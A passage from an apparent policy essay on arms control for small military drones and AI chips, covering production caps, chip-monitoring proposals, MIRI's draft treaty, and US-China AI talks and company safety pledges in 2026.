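Small drones are harder to limit because they need neither rare machines nor large buildings. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, usually into a target. It planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025 for roughly $600 each. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in June 2025 that his country could make more than 8 million drones of all types a year but had money for far fewer. Vladimir Putin said that Russia's forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. These are claims by governments at war, and output has probably changed since.

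At the production rate Zelensky gave, Ukraine could make a million drones in six and a half weeks. If a treaty capped its output at 100,000 a year, its factories could fill that quota in less than five days. They could then switch to civilian drones or stand idle, and would still be ready for a breakout. A ceiling on output would therefore do little unless the treaty also reduced capacity, which would mean closing civilian factories.

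Inspectors would also have trouble finding the production capacity. Fifty workshops that each assembled 1,000 drones a month would make 600,000 a year, and none would need much more than workbenches, hand tools and storage space. If a boxed drone takes up 30 litres, a million of them would fit into one large warehouse. Tracking parts wouldn't help much either, because farmers, film crews and hobbyists use the same motors, batteries and cameras, which makes small armed drones among the hardest weapons to distinguish from civilian products.

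Chip limits would hardly affect autonomous drones. A processor with perhaps a thousandth of an H100's computing power can be enough to recognise a vehicle in a camera image, and developers can train the software for this with far fewer than 10^22 operations. A limit on large data centres might keep a state from developing an AI system that could plan a campaign for a million drones, but it would not stop the drones from finding their own targets.

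A production limit could still work for some of the larger weapons. Russia assembles long-range drones at a large plant in Yelabuga, Tatarstan. The drones are based on an Iranian design and weigh about 200 kilograms. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated the output of such drones at about 2,700 a month in 2025. Satellite images can show a plant of that size expanding, and inspectors at the gates could count aircraft with a wingspan of two and a half metres and compare the count with engine deliveries.

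Explosives are another possible bottleneck, though a weak one. Arming 4.5 million small drones with a kilogram each would take 4,500 tonnes, enough to fill about 450,000 large artillery shells at 10 kilograms each. A country with a big ammunition industry could divert that much from shells. Inspectors would learn more from tracking explosives in a country that made few shells, where a new explosives plant would stand out.

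Negotiators could also control military components such as jam-resistant radios, fuses and warheads made for small drones. This would slow production of the best models. But soldiers in Ukraine have shown that an improvised drone with an old anti-tank grenade can destroy an armoured vehicle. A limit on small drones would probably make a surprise build-up more expensive and less reliable, but it could not keep the number of drones low.

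In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping addressed the use of such weapons without limiting their number. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A strike by one small drone might not count as major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. Altmann's doubt that inspectors could verify such a rule applies here too.

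### Arguments against a deal on chips

Several objections to AI agreements became more pressing in 2026, including that there is too little time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with built-in monitoring strong enough to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop. If the number of operations needed for a given system fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 9 to 243 in that time.

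Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start by monitoring AI chips with people and cameras. Governments would begin monitoring groups of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, groups of 1,000 by the tenth day and groups of 100 by the hundredth. Most AI chips are in a small number of large facilities, so the first steps would cover most of the capacity. The plan depends on intelligence agencies having already located the large sites and on governments wanting an agreement. The researchers admit that governments do not yet want one.

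A second objection is that the United States leads China in AI chips, whereas the Cold War superpowers could freeze their missile numbers when they were roughly equal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Americans worry about losing their technological lead, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own plan.

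The balance between the United States and China is more even than a count of chips suggests. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts the United States ahead in computing power and capital, and China ahead in electricity generation, freely available AI models and the use of AI in industry. Negotiators could trade these advantages, for example by giving China access to monitored data centres in return for limits on its chip factories. Salib proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade to get Beijing to accept a mutual deal. China might sign under that threat, but it would then have a reason to leave the deal once it could make its own chips.

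Many American critics also expect China to cheat, in line with Dodge's view of hostile states. Chip smuggling gives some support to this view, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for ten hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

Supporters reply that the draft does not rely on trust. Both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites, and each would have inspectors at the other's monitored sites. Most new chips would also come from plants outside China, which would make it harder for Beijing to falsify production records. Supporters also distinguish smuggling from breaking a treaty, because China never agreed to the American export controls. But these replies are weaker for chips that China makes itself or has already hidden. Chinese officials would also have similar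 doubts about secret American data centres.

The last objection is that arms control institutions are not suited to AI. Their inspectors mostly deal with materials and weapons that change slowly, whereas companies replace AI chips every few years and can change a program overnight. If governments revised a limit on AI training as slowly as they have revised the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, the limit would be useless long before they finished.

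MIRI proposes letting the head of the inspectorate change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. In an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the council had 15 members and decided most matters by majority. In the later draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each has a veto. Two members can agree faster than fifteen, but either can block a change if it benefits from the outdated limit.

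### Whether the race has already started

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Neither statement mentions a limit on chips, data centres or training.

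Progress since then has been slow. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced systems before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the warning channel was still not working in mid-November and that officials relied on direct contacts instead. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* quotes Trump's speech to the wider summit there, in which he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

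Meanwhile, the United States and China were competing harder. Days before the summit, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting their AI supply chains. Washington also restricted overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and required licences for chip exports to five more countries. China had launched its own AI organisation in July, and The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* counts 37 members. The American rules are unilateral, and they limit China's computing capacity but not the growth of American production.

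American companies have also made promises, but these cover safety procedures rather than quantity. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which AP described as an agreement to "self-police". Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed his company to admitting independent evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The evaluators' work could help a later inspectorate understand what it can learn from such access. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

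It is too late to agree on chip limits before a race. More than 20 million advanced chips exist, the leading companies are training systems far above MIRI's ceiling, and each government treats computing power as a matter of national security. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips, a belief that gives Washington less reason to accept an equal limit. The war in Ukraine ended any chance of limiting small drones before a race.

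Even so, the two governments are not in a crisis. They meet regularly and expect to hold another summit in Miami in December. Some of the hardest problems for inspectors may still be avoidable. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state data centres probably did not exist yet. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a hidden factory for the most advanced AI chips, and expect this to remain true for some years. An agreement reached soon would still have to deal with existing chips, but it could start before governments had built secret sites for the next ones.

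Some technical preparation is under way. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could verify commitments on AI safety. MIRI's plan for reaching an agreement begins with joint declarations and a secure channel between officials, which resemble what Trump and Xi agreed on in the autumn. Each government would then confidentially disclose the location and capacity of its most important data centres every year. Neither has announced that it will do this.
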